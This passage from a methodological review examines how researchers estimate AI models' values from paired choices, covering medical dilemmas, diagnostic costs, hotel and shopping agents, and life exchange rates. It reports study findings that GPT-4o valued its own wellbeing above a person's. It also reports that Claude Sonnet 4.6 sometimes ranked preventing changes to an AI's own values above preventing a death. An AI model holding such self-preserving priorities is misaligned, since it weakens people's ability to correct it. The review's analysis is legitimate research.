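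| Principle | Weight | Share of the total weight | Profile if all weights are halved | Profile | Profile if all weights are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.8 | 42% | 43% | 61% | 86% |
| Beneficence | 0.4 | 21% | 20% | 13% | 4% |
| Nonmaleficence | 0.5 | 26% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| Justice | 0.2 | 11% | 14% | 6% | 1% |

In all three versions, autonomy counts exactly twice as much as beneficence. Doubling the weights only makes the choices more consistent, so the probability of an involuntary hold falls from 40% to 31%. But autonomy's share rises from 61% to 86%, so a reader would probably conclude that the second chooser cares much more about autonomy.

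The formula has the opposite problem when the weights are equal. Someone who tosses a coin on every case has four weights of zero, and someone who applies all four principles firmly and equally might have four weights of 2. Both get a profile of 25% for each principle.

To set the scale, Chandak and colleagues ran a simulation, described in the paper's appendix. They created 500 artificial choosers whose true weights added up to one, simulated their choices, and estimated their weights from these choices. The softmax formula came closest to the true weights when T was 0.262. The method recovers the profiles of such choosers accurately, but the weights of a real model or physician need not add up to one. Requiring them to do so fixes the scale in advance at a low level. Given an option that promotes autonomy and a neutral one, even an artificial chooser who cares only about autonomy picks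 the first just 73% of the time.

For real models, the scale mainly reflects how well the tags explain the decisions across cases. A model could choose the same option ten times out of ten in each case and still have small weights if the tags hardly predict which option it picks.

The overall size of a model's weights can decide whether it counts as an outlier, even when the ratios between the weights stay the same. Halving all of GPT-5.2's weights would reduce its distance from the pooled physicians from 0.176 to about 0.083, well within the physicians' range. Doubling all of Claude Opus 4.5's weights would increase its distance from 0.128 to about 0.30, far outside that range.

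Chandak and colleagues tried several other ways of estimating the weights, but kept T at 0.262 each time, so these checks don't test the choice of scale. Firth's method changed the models' profiles very little. Ridge estimation, which shrinks the weights, changed the profiles more as the penalty grew, as one would expect if the profiles depend on scale.

The physicians' profile has a related problem, because pooling the votes of people with different priorities shrinks the estimated weights and so makes the profile more even. When the researchers instead estimated separate weights for each physician in a joint model with partial pooling, the group's average share for autonomy rose from 43.7% to 55.8%. The same four models were still the clearest outliers, but four more, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably lay outside the physicians' range too. Chandak and colleagues attribute the additional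 outliers partly to partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for individual physicians toward the group average and so narrows their range.

### When other physicians assign the tags

The order of the four principles doesn't depend on the scale. Autonomy comes last for all four outlying models and first for the pooled physicians. But the order depends on the tags, which physicians often disagree about.

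Eight physicians tagged the 50 cases again without seeing the original tags. Two physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time on average. Most of their disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, and only 17% were about whether it promoted or violated the principle. The researchers then replaced an original tag whenever most of the new ratings favoured a different one, and re-estimated the weights from the same decisions.

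This changed only 38 of the 400 tags, but the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for just 2 of the 12 models, and the top principle for 6. The test was lenient, since the researchers kept the original tag in the 142 places where the new ratings had no majority. All eight physicians had also helped write or approve the benchmark. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a statement such as "this model puts beneficence first" without checking it against other tags.

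Comparisons with the physicians were more stable. Gemini and Mistral's model remained the closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest away. This is reasonable evidence that the last three models decide differently from the physicians, but not that autonomy accounts for 6% or 13% of the models' priorities.

Choices can also be compared directly, without tags or weights. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, pairs of physicians in 38% to 82%, and pairs of one model and one physician in 28% to 76%. The models agreed with each other more often than the physicians did, although the models' profiles are about as varied as the physicians'. Part of the difference may come from noise, because the researchers used each model's most common answer out of ten but had only one answer from each physician.

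The results also apply only to the model versions tested. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's, and its distance of 0.141 was just within the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

### Asking for probabilities first

Even with better tags, VALUEPRISM would still have the problem of the doctor's threshold. A model may recommend an involuntary hold because it gives great weight to preventing harm, or because it assigns harm a high probability. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, note that medical decision analysts have separated the value of an outcome from its probability since the 1950s. In their example, a 14-year-old boy of below-average height might receive growth hormone. The boy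 and his doctor may disagree about how likely he is to grow taller, or about whether an extra two centimetres are worth two years of daily injections.

Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for the probability of disease and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and counted these as four models. The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. In each case the model could answer that the disease was present or absent, or defer the decision.

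The doctor's expected cost is (1 − p) × F for diagnosing the disease and p × M for ruling it out, where p is the probability of disease and M and F are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Deferring has a cost, D. The researchers use the negatives of these costs as the systematic utilities in a logit model and estimate M, F and D from the decisions. They interpret only the ratios M/F and D/F, which don't depend on the scale, so the study avoids the problem with VALUEPRISM's percentages.

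If M is 4, F is 1 and D is 0.5, then without the random term the model rules out the disease when p is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when p is above 50%, and defers in between. If D is 0.1 instead, the model defers whenever p is between 2.5% and 90%. If it defers on every patient, the analyst learns that D is small compared with M and F, but not whether M or F is larger. Yamin and colleagues found that some models deferred almost every time in their standard prompt, so the estimates of M/F for those models deserve little confidence.

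The method also requires the model to act on the probability it reports. Random errors in the reports seem to have little effect. When the researchers added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median estimated ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports instead of using one changed it by less than 2%. These checks don't test for a systematic gap between what the model reports and what it acts on. If a model always reports a risk of 20% but decides as if it were 50%, the estimated costs will be wrong however often the researchers repeat the question.

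### Stated costs and estimated costs

Yamin and colleagues next checked how well the estimated costs described each model's behaviour. For every patient, they calculated which decision had the lowest expected cost given the model's own probability, and counted how often the model had made that decision. They did the same with the costs the models stated when asked, both for a disease in general and for a particular patient.

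| Model | Costs stated for the disease | Costs stated for the patient | Costs estimated from decisions | Estimated again after the model was given its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |

The estimated costs match 61% to 82% of the decisions, compared with 24% to 60% for the stated costs. For Llama, the costs stated for a particular patient match about as many decisions as the estimated ones. The estimated costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions, but it is probably small because there are only two ratios for each model and disease.

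A high match can also come from very uniform behaviour. The most extreme contrast is for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where its estimated costs match 98.6% of its decisions and its stated costs match none. This is probably because it almost always deferred, while its stated costs implied that it should diagnose. It may therefore have followed a simple cautious habit rather than weighed the costs against each other.

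Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models describe their own objectives poorly. But they asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a diagnostic support system. A doctor could sincerely say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still fail to act on it. The low figures show that the models' recommendations differ from their decisions. To test whether a model can describe its own decisions, the researchers would have to ask it to predict them or to state the costs behind them.

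The models' explanations in VALUEPRISM are no better a guide to their priorities. On average, they mentioned 86% of the relevant principles on each side of a dilemma, but the recommendations hardly varied. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot with two patient cases. Four models acknowledged the patient's stated wishes every time, but their own ratings of how aggressive their recommendations were changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

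The last column of the table shows that when the prompt included each model's own earlier probability estimate, the models deferred less, and their decisions fitted a single set of costs much better. This is surprising, because telling someone a probability she already believes shouldn't change her decision. Either the models had not been using that estimate when it wasn't in the prompt, or seeing a number there changed how they decided.

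### Telling the models which costs to use

A hospital may want to set the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral itself. Yamin and colleagues gave the models explicit values for these costs, then estimated the costs again from the new decisions. The estimated cost ratios usually moved towards the instructed values, but many stopped short or went too far. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. This happened most often with DeepSeek-R1.

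The researchers also tested whether the estimates could predict how much an instruction would help, measured by the reduction in the total cost of the decisions. They calculated this total from the patients' true conditions and the costs in the instruction. Suppose a simulated chooser with the model's probabilities would incur a total cost of 200 if it used the model's original estimated costs, and 150 if it used the instructed costs. The predicted reduction is 25%. If the model's actual decisions cost 220 before the instruction and 187 afterwards, the actual reduction is 15%. Yamin and colleagues calculated both reductions for every model, disease and set of costs, and correlated the predicted reductions with the actual ones.

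They made a similar comparison for another prompt, which gave the model the true probability of disease but no costs. Here the simulated chooser switches from the model's own probabilities to the true ones.

| What the prompt supplies | What changes in the simulation | Correlation with the actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The estimated costs become the instructed ones | 0.56 |
| Costs | The estimated costs become those estimated again after the prompt | 0.91 |
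| True probabilities | The model's probabilities become the true ones | −0.26 |
| True probabilities | The same, and the costs become those estimated again after the prompt | 0.75 |

The correlations of 0.56 and −0.26 come from forecasts, because the researchers could have calculated those predictions before giving the prompt. The other two predictions use decisions made after the prompt, so they only show how well changes in costs and probabilities can describe what happened.

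For the cost prompts, the forecast is moderately useful, and the rise to 0.91 suggests that it went wrong mostly because the models adopted the instructed costs imperfectly. But a correlation doesn't show that the predicted reductions were the right size, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

The forecast failed for the probability prompts. The theory predicts a positive relationship between predicted and actual gains, but there is no sign of one. The correlation is weakly negative, and it comes from only 16 combinations of model and disease, each counted once for every set of costs, so it is poor evidence that larger predicted gains lead to smaller actual ones. When the researchers estimated the costs again, the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. The prompt, which was meant to correct the models' beliefs, had also changed their apparent priorities.

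A hospital that gives one of these models a risk calculator therefore can't assume that only the probabilities will change, as the simple theory assumes for a doctor. It would have to re-estimate the model's costs with the calculator in place.

### What each design can identify

VALUEPRISM covers conflicts that the diagnostic tasks leave out. Yamin and colleagues can estimate how a model weighs a missed case of diabetes against a false alarm, but not whether it would override a patient's wishes in order to prevent harm. VALUEPRISM also has a panel of physicians who answered the same cases, so Chandak and colleagues can say which models decide differently from most physicians. The diagnostic study has no such panel, so readers can't tell from it whether a model that counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm is more cautious than most doctors.

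The diagnostic study can separate priorities from beliefs, provided that the models use the probabilities they report. Its attributes are also less open to dispute, because a diagnosis either misses a disease or doesn't, whereas two physicians may disagree about whether an option violates justice. VALUEPRISM has no correct answers to compare with, but the researchers in the diagnostic study know which patients had the disease, so they can calculate how much of a model's poor performance comes from misjudging risks and how much comes from giving outcomes unsuitable weights.

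Researchers could combine the two designs by adding a question about probabilities to the ethical dilemmas. Suppose two models both recommend holding the psychiatric patient, but one puts the risk of serious harm after discharge at 40% and the other at 5%. VALUEPRISM treats the two recommendations as identical evidence about nonmaleficence, although the second model accepts the same loss of freedom to prevent a much smaller risk. With the probabilities, an analyst could multiply the harm tag by each model's reported risk and estimate a separate weight for the harm itself. The physicians would also have to report probabilities, since they may disagree about the risk as much as about the value of autonomy.

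## Applications to AI systems outside medicine

Unlike a diagnosis, an AI assistant's choice of hotel room can't be checked against a correct answer. But because rooms have prices, a researcher can express the assistant's estimated weights in money, and its user can judge whether she would pay as much. Other researchers have asked language models to compare outcomes with no attributes in common, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a gift of $10,000.

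### Hotel rooms

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, adapted a Hong Kong hotel choice experiment that other researchers had published in 2015. They combined seven attributes into all 480 possible rooms and paired the rooms at random to make 240 menus. In the prompt, they told the language model that it was the assistant of a user who relies on it for every decision, and that it had to answer A or B. They set the temperature to 0, fitted a logit model with a constant for option B, and calculated willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars per night (HK$100 is about US$13).

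| What the extra payment buys | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People in the 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| A smartphone to use during the stay | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
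| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The choices of all three models imply a lower willingness to pay than people's for the view and a higher floor, and a much higher one for club access and free cancellation. If club access added HK$1,000 to the price of an otherwise identical room, then with position effects removed, Llama and GPT-4o would usually choose the room with access, while Gemini and the average person would usually choose the one without. Llama's two highest figures are extrapolations, because prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no two rooms on a menu differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

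The constant for option B was −1.98 for Llama and −2.42 for Gemini, so both favoured the room listed first. Because Gemini's price coefficient is about eleven times Llama's, being listed first was worth about HK$960 with Llama but only about HK$100 with Gemini. When the researchers swapped the rooms in every pair, most estimates stayed fairly close to the first set, but GPT-4o's estimated value of the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Rewording the prompt hardly changed Gemini's estimates, but Llama's varied so much that a few became negative.

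The length of a description mattered too. The value of club access fell by about half in all three models when the prompt didn't explain that the club includes breakfast and evening cocktails. Adding a passage about beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. This could be rational, since breakfast is a good reason to pay for a club, but a hotel that writes its own listings could use the effect to charge more.

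Reusens and colleagues then told the models something about the user. The business traveller's company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, while the student wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Other prompts listed three earlier choices in which the user had always taken the more expensive room, or always the cheaper one. The value of club access changed as follows:

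| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Three expensive choices | about 12,000 | about 11,500 | about 8,500 |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |
| Student | −190 | 160 | no estimate |
| Student with three cheap choices | 181 | 243 | no estimate |

In the 2015 study, business travellers would pay HK$513 for the club and leisure travellers HK$411. An assistant should adapt to its user, but these shifts are far larger than the difference between the two groups of people. The figure of HK$92,562 is so large because the researchers divide by the price coefficient, which is close to zero when the company pays. It is 58 times the largest price difference on any menu and doesn't mean that Gemini would spend that much. When the business traveller had also made three expensive choices, Gemini's price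 coefficient became positive, meaning that a higher price made it more likely to choose an option, other things being equal. Reusens and colleagues suspect that it treated a high price as a sign of comfort.

For the student, Gemini's choices depended only on price, which is a case of separation. The choices show only that the better amenities in these pairs were never worth the price difference, which was at least HK$400. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheaper room in more than 95% of the pairs, so their estimates for the student depend on the few pairs in which they took the more expensive one.

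The researchers also tested four smaller models, Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and a version of Claude Haiku, but left them out of the results. Their recurring problems were a very low pseudo-R-squared, a strong tendency to pick the first room, and a positive price coefficient. Llama 3.2 always picked the first room, so its answers contain no information about the attributes. Dropping these models is reasonable when the aim is to report prices. However, the study can't show that language models in general have a stable willingness to pay, because the researchers selected models whose choices gave sensible estimates.

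### Shopping pages

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop. The agents read a screenshot of the page and put one product in the basket. Each page had eight listings in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The prompt asked for a choice that would suit "a typical person".

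For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages on which they randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Random prices keep unseen quality out of the price coefficient. They fitted a logit model with a constant for each product and the logarithm of price as an attribute. With price in logarithms, willingness to pay is a percentage. If a label has the coefficient b and the logarithm of price has the coefficient −c, the seller can multiply the price by

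exp(b / c)

without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label has a coefficient of 1.060 and c is 1.623, so the seller can multiply the price by exp(0.653), or 1.92. The published coefficients give these price changes:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
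| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Each effect has the same direction for all the agents but differs in size. The agents also favour different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. The coefficients imply that if all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27%. A shop therefore can't identify one best position for all agents.

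Allouah and colleagues also ran tests in which one product was better than several otherwise identical ones. When its rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4o 71.7% of the time. These failures violate dominance, which none of the models in the portfolio experiment did. Claude still chose the better-rated product 71% of the time, whereas its logit coefficients, with eight products and position effects included, predict only about 18%.

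This gap, which the paper doesn't calculate, has the same cause as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. On an ordinary page, the products differ in brand, picture and description, and Claude's reaction to these details varies from page to page, which the logit formula treats as random. Otherwise identical products share these details, so little of this variation remains, and a small advantage in rating decides the choice much more often. The coefficients therefore describe pages of varied products and can badly mispredict choices between near-copies.

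Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effects. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still had some effect. Position and labels also mattered when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, so the effects don't come only from how the agents read images.

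A seller can also rewrite a product's description. The researchers had another language model do this for one product without inventing features, and the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

The main weakness is that the estimates are specific to particular versions of the agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row between its preview and its official release. The study also pools all the categories, which means assuming that a 10% price rise matters as much for toothpaste as for a washing machine. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a four-page version of the study in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference 2026.

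### States of the world

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), gives each outcome its own utility instead of varying attributes, as a researcher can with hotel rooms and products. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order and averaged the answers.

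Their statistical model is Thurstone's. The utility of outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), independent of the other outcomes, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that the mean of x is 1 higher than the mean of y. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model chooses x 92% of the time, and if both are 1, it chooses x 76% of the time. The separate standard deviations matter more than the use of normal instead of Gumbel terms, because they allow a language model to be consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others, whereas the ordinary logit model has one scale for all of them.

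With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, choosing new pairs whose estimated utilities were close or that involved outcomes with few comparisons so far. Asking about every pair is practical with fewer outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same statistical model for 144 scenarios and asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

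### Coherence and the size of the language model

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by fitting the utilities to some of the pairs and predicting which outcome the language model would usually choose in the others. In the version they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, the predictions were right for 92.0% of GPT-4o's pairs. They were right for 50.3% when the answers were coin tosses, so the method doesn't find coherence in noise.

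Accuracy rose with the language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow. The results could also arise because larger models understand the descriptions better and depend less on the order of the options. Both changes would make their choices easier to predict, even if those choices did not express values.

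The measure is also lenient, because it only requires the right direction for each pair. Many pairs are easy, such as an asteroid impact against a kayak, and a language model could get all of these right even if its choices between similar outcomes were unstable.

A harder test used questions with free-text answers, such as which painting the language model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities also predict free-text answers to some extent, although the answers were statements about hypothetical situations.

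Some language models always answered A, or always B, when they had no clear preference between the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other answer. In support, they report that the utilities fit much better when the answers are averaged over both orders of the outcomes, which turns such answers into 50–50 splits. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models simply had a position bias, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

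### How the exchange rates work

The study's best-known results are exchange rates between lives. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers estimated the utility of several quantities N and fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

They discarded goods for which the curve fitted badly. Suppose that the curves for two countries have the same slope a but different constants, b1 and b2. One life in the first country then has the same utility as

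exp((b1 − b2) / a)

lives in the second. If a is 0.5 and the constants differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity, so the researchers combine comparisons in both directions.

"Utility Engineering" reports that, judging by GPT-4o's choices, about ten lives in the United States are worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives are worth one atheist life. It also reports that GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranks above that of a middle-class American in those choices.

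These ratios depend on both nationality and how strongly the language model responds to the number of lives. In the invented example, halving the slope to 0.25 without changing the gap between the countries raises the exchange rate from 10 to 100. A language model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it favours one country only slightly. The same problem arose with the business traveller's hotel prices, where the researchers divided by a price coefficient close to zero.

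The prompt also called the two options "observations about the state of the world" and did not say that choosing one group meant letting the other die. GPT-4o's choices may reflect which event would be better news, given its assumptions about everything else. A ratio of 10 to 1 therefore doesn't establish that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person if it had to allocate a treatment. The order of the countries rests on fewer assumptions than the ratios, because finding it doesn't require dividing by the slope or taking an exponential.

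### The same outcomes in other contexts

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities changed when they translated the questions, relabelled the options or placed the questions after a long software log. The correlations between versions were high. None of these changes gave the language model a different task to do while it chose.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues supplied such tasks in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), repeating the experiment with 50 of the outcomes and five newer or similar language models. In four of the five contexts, the language model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two outcomes as part of the task. In the fifth, it was asked only the question. It could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs, ten times in each order, and fitted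 Thurstone's model separately for each context.

The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But similar outcomes often changed places, especially within animals and within human lives. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes, which is the ratio of their utilities with "no change" set to zero. For each pair, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest.

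| Language model | Outcomes whose rank differed significantly between at least two contexts | Largest exchange rate divided by the smallest, median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The average of the medians is 2.47. For a typical pair, the amount of money equivalent to a human life nearly doubled from one context to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

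Scale can't explain these shifts, because it cancels in a ratio. Sampling error explains some of them, since the largest of five estimates exceeds the smallest even when the true value stays the same. Denominators close to zero probably account for the most extreme cases, such as the 5% of Mistral's pairs that shifted by a factor of more than 155.

In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues found that context affected the answers of Llama 3.3 (70B) more than wording did. They asked the model which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Its answers differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts, but in only 3 of 30 between paraphrases, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

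The results are compatible with the finding that larger language models are more coherent, because a model can have one consistent set of utilities when it writes a news article and another when it writes a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the model may be choosing what it expects the user to want in that kind of text. Whatever the cause, an exchange rate measured with the bare question poorly predicts the rate in another task.

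### Tasks and values as options

Developers also run paired-choice tests on their own systems. Trhlik and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. They report that the pairwise preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how, but that the test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about AI welfare. A single ranking of a system's preferred tasks would not show such changes.

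Researchers can also treat values as the options. In the dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues gave to 24 models, each choice counts as a win for one value over another, such as privacy over truthfulness, and the wins produce a ranking. The ranking depends on which dilemmas the researchers wrote. Suppose a model chooses privacy over truthfulness 80% of the time when a leak would be serious and 30% of the time when it would be trivial. If 80% of the dilemmas involve serious leaks, privacy wins 70% of them and ranks higher than truthfulness. If only 20% do, privacy wins 40% and ranks lower, although the model responds to each kind of leak as before.

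Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and the seriousness of the conflict can vary within each pair. Generating many dilemmas with a language model doesn't solve this problem, because the model may consistently write more serious consequences for some values than for others. A researcher can reduce the problem by varying the stakes separately from the values and adding them to the utility function, so that the estimate for privacy depends less on how serious the average leak is.

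### Prices, rankings and orderings of principles

The hotel study's estimates can be used to predict whether a traveller's AI assistant would pay HK$600 extra for club access, given the prompt that the researchers used. Gemini usually would, because its estimated willingness to pay for club access is HK$849. The same coefficients predict choices between rooms that never appeared together, because every room is a combination of the same seven attributes. These predictions assume that the effects of the attributes add up and that prices stay within the range of the experiment.

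If the researchers had treated each complete room as a separate outcome in Thurstone's model, they could have ranked the 480 rooms and predicted choices between pairs they hadn't asked about. But they would have no utility for a room with a new feature, or for an old room at a new price. To put a price on the club, they would have to assume how utility changes with money, as Mazeika and colleagues do for numbers of lives when they fit a logarithmic curve.

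An ordering of principles is even less informative. If the traveller knew only that her assistant ranks comfort above thrift, she couldn't tell whether it would pay HK$600 or HK$6,000 for the club. To predict the choice, she would also need to know how much comfort the club provides and how much the assistant would pay for that comfort.

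## Whether the estimated weights are the AI system's values

In the hotel experiment, Gemini's choices imply that club access is worth HK$849 a night. A reader could interpret that figure in three ways, each requiring more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | What it means for the hotel assistant | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights summarise choices on these menus | With this prompt and these rooms, it chooses as if club access were worth HK$849 | The weights predict held-out menus and hold when the wording or layout changes but the options don't |
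| The weights predict choices in other settings | It would also pay about HK$849 extra when it books a real room | The system acts as the weights imply in a task that played no part in the estimation |
| The weights describe something in the system that guides its behaviour | Part of its computation represents how good each room is, and that part affects which room it picks | Researchers can read the weights from the system's internal state, and altering that state alters the choice |

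The as-if reading of utility requires only that the estimated weights summarize the system's choices and predict them well. The mental-state reading also requires the claim about the system's internal workings to be true, and may require more.

### Changes of wording and format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four answers on a scale, for example from "Very important" to "Not at all important". The researchers reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers vary between 15 countries, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

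The same researchers also had the models judge 600 pairs of cover letters. Each pair was one letter that GPT-4o had rewritten in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the tones covered six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied the rating scale, whether the model rated the two letters together or separately, whether it gave reasons before rating, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The ratings shifted significantly at the 5% level in 14 of the 24 combinations of a change and a cultural dimension, compared with about one expected by chance. But some of these changes are more than superficial, since a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter, and a model that reasons first may judge better.

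Khan and colleagues then re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives saved in every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country in each pair, the countries got unequal scores. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time.

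Khan and colleagues take the neutral answers as a sign that GPT-4o values the lives equally, but a small preference could produce them too. Suppose that country A leads country B by d in utility, and that the model states a preference only when the difference, including the random terms, exceeds a threshold c. In a logit model,

P(states a preference for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − d))

P(states a preference for B) = 1 / (1 + exp(c + d))

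and otherwise the model answers "No preference". If d is 0.5 and c is 7, it gives the neutral answer 99.8% of the time. Without a neutral answer, c is 0 and it chooses A 62% of the time. A single utility function can therefore produce both results. The neutral answers would also fit a d of exactly zero, or a model that has learned in training to answer this way whenever someone asks about the worth of different nationalities.

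Defenders of choice experiments can make the same reply to other evidence of instability. Once analysts measure the effect of a format, they can include it in the logit model, as Buchanan and Foster did with position. This works if the format changes all the log-odds in the same way. Suppose an AI system's log-odds of choosing the safer portfolio are 1.0 on one menu and 2.0 on another, and a new layout changes them to 1.5 and 2.5. Adding a constant of 0.5 for the new layout accounts for both changes. But if the new layout gives 2.0 and 1.0, the order has reversed, and no constant or positive multiplier can turn the old log-odds into the new ones. The analyst then needs separate weights for each layout. Llama 3.1 (8B) posed a similar problem in the portfolio experiment, because its risk aversion almost vanished when the researchers listed the figures compactly.

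Khan and colleagues don't consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, which makes it harder to pick the format that gives the most striking result, and that they try to overturn their own findings.

### From choices to other behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether a model's preferences between possible recipients of donations predict what it does in separate conversations. They asked five leading models, which they don't name, to compare all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. They then gave the models several other tasks:

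| Task | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advise a user which of two recipients to give to | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Give donation advice when free to refuse | All five models refused more often for recipients they liked less |
| Answer reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relation |
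| Use tools to solve research and hacking problems for a recipient's benefit | No significant difference in any model |

The preferences predict donation advice very well, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. The prompt also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to follow their own preferences. In the reading test, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh any preference about who benefits.

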